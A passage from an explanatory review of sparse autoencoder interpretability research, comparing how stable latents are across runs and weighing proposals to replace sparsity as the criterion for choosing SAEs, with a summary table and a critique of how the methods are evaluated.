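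In Paulo and Belrose's experiments too, latents that more SAEs shared had higher automated scores on average. But many latents without a match also scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, which scored 0.865. Discarding every latent that failed to reappear would therefore remove some with good descriptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability along with tests of how latents affect the model's output, and treating an SAE's latents as one valid decomposition among several.

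### Which proposals replace sparsity?

| Proposal | Role of sparsity | Evidence on interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Description length | L0 is part of the cost | Digit features judged by eye |
| End-to-end training | L1 penalty remains | Same automated scores at similar L0 |
| Top-AFA | L0 follows from the activation's length | None |
| AdaptiveK | k varies from 20 to 320, with an L1 penalty | Mainly a few examples |
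| OrtSAE | BatchTopK limit remains | Comparable automated scores |
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Limit applies only to the unpredictable part | Example latents |
| Agreement between runs | Depends on the SAEs | Shared latents score higher on average |

Description length and Top-AFA go furthest in removing L0 as a target, but both still favor few active latents. Each active latent makes the description longer, and Top-AFA stops adding latents once the activation vector reaches the target norm. Temporal Feature Analysis is the only proposal here that drops sparsity for a large part of the activation, and that part is the hardest to interpret one latent at a time.

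None of these studies asked people to rate SAEs chosen by the new criterion against SAEs chosen by sparsity and reconstruction. The comparable automated scores for OrtSAE and end-to-end training don't show whether the new latents are better, because the scores barely change with absorption and don't test whether a latent's direction is right. A fair test would ask people who don't know how the SAE was chosen to predict when a latent fires and what changing it does.
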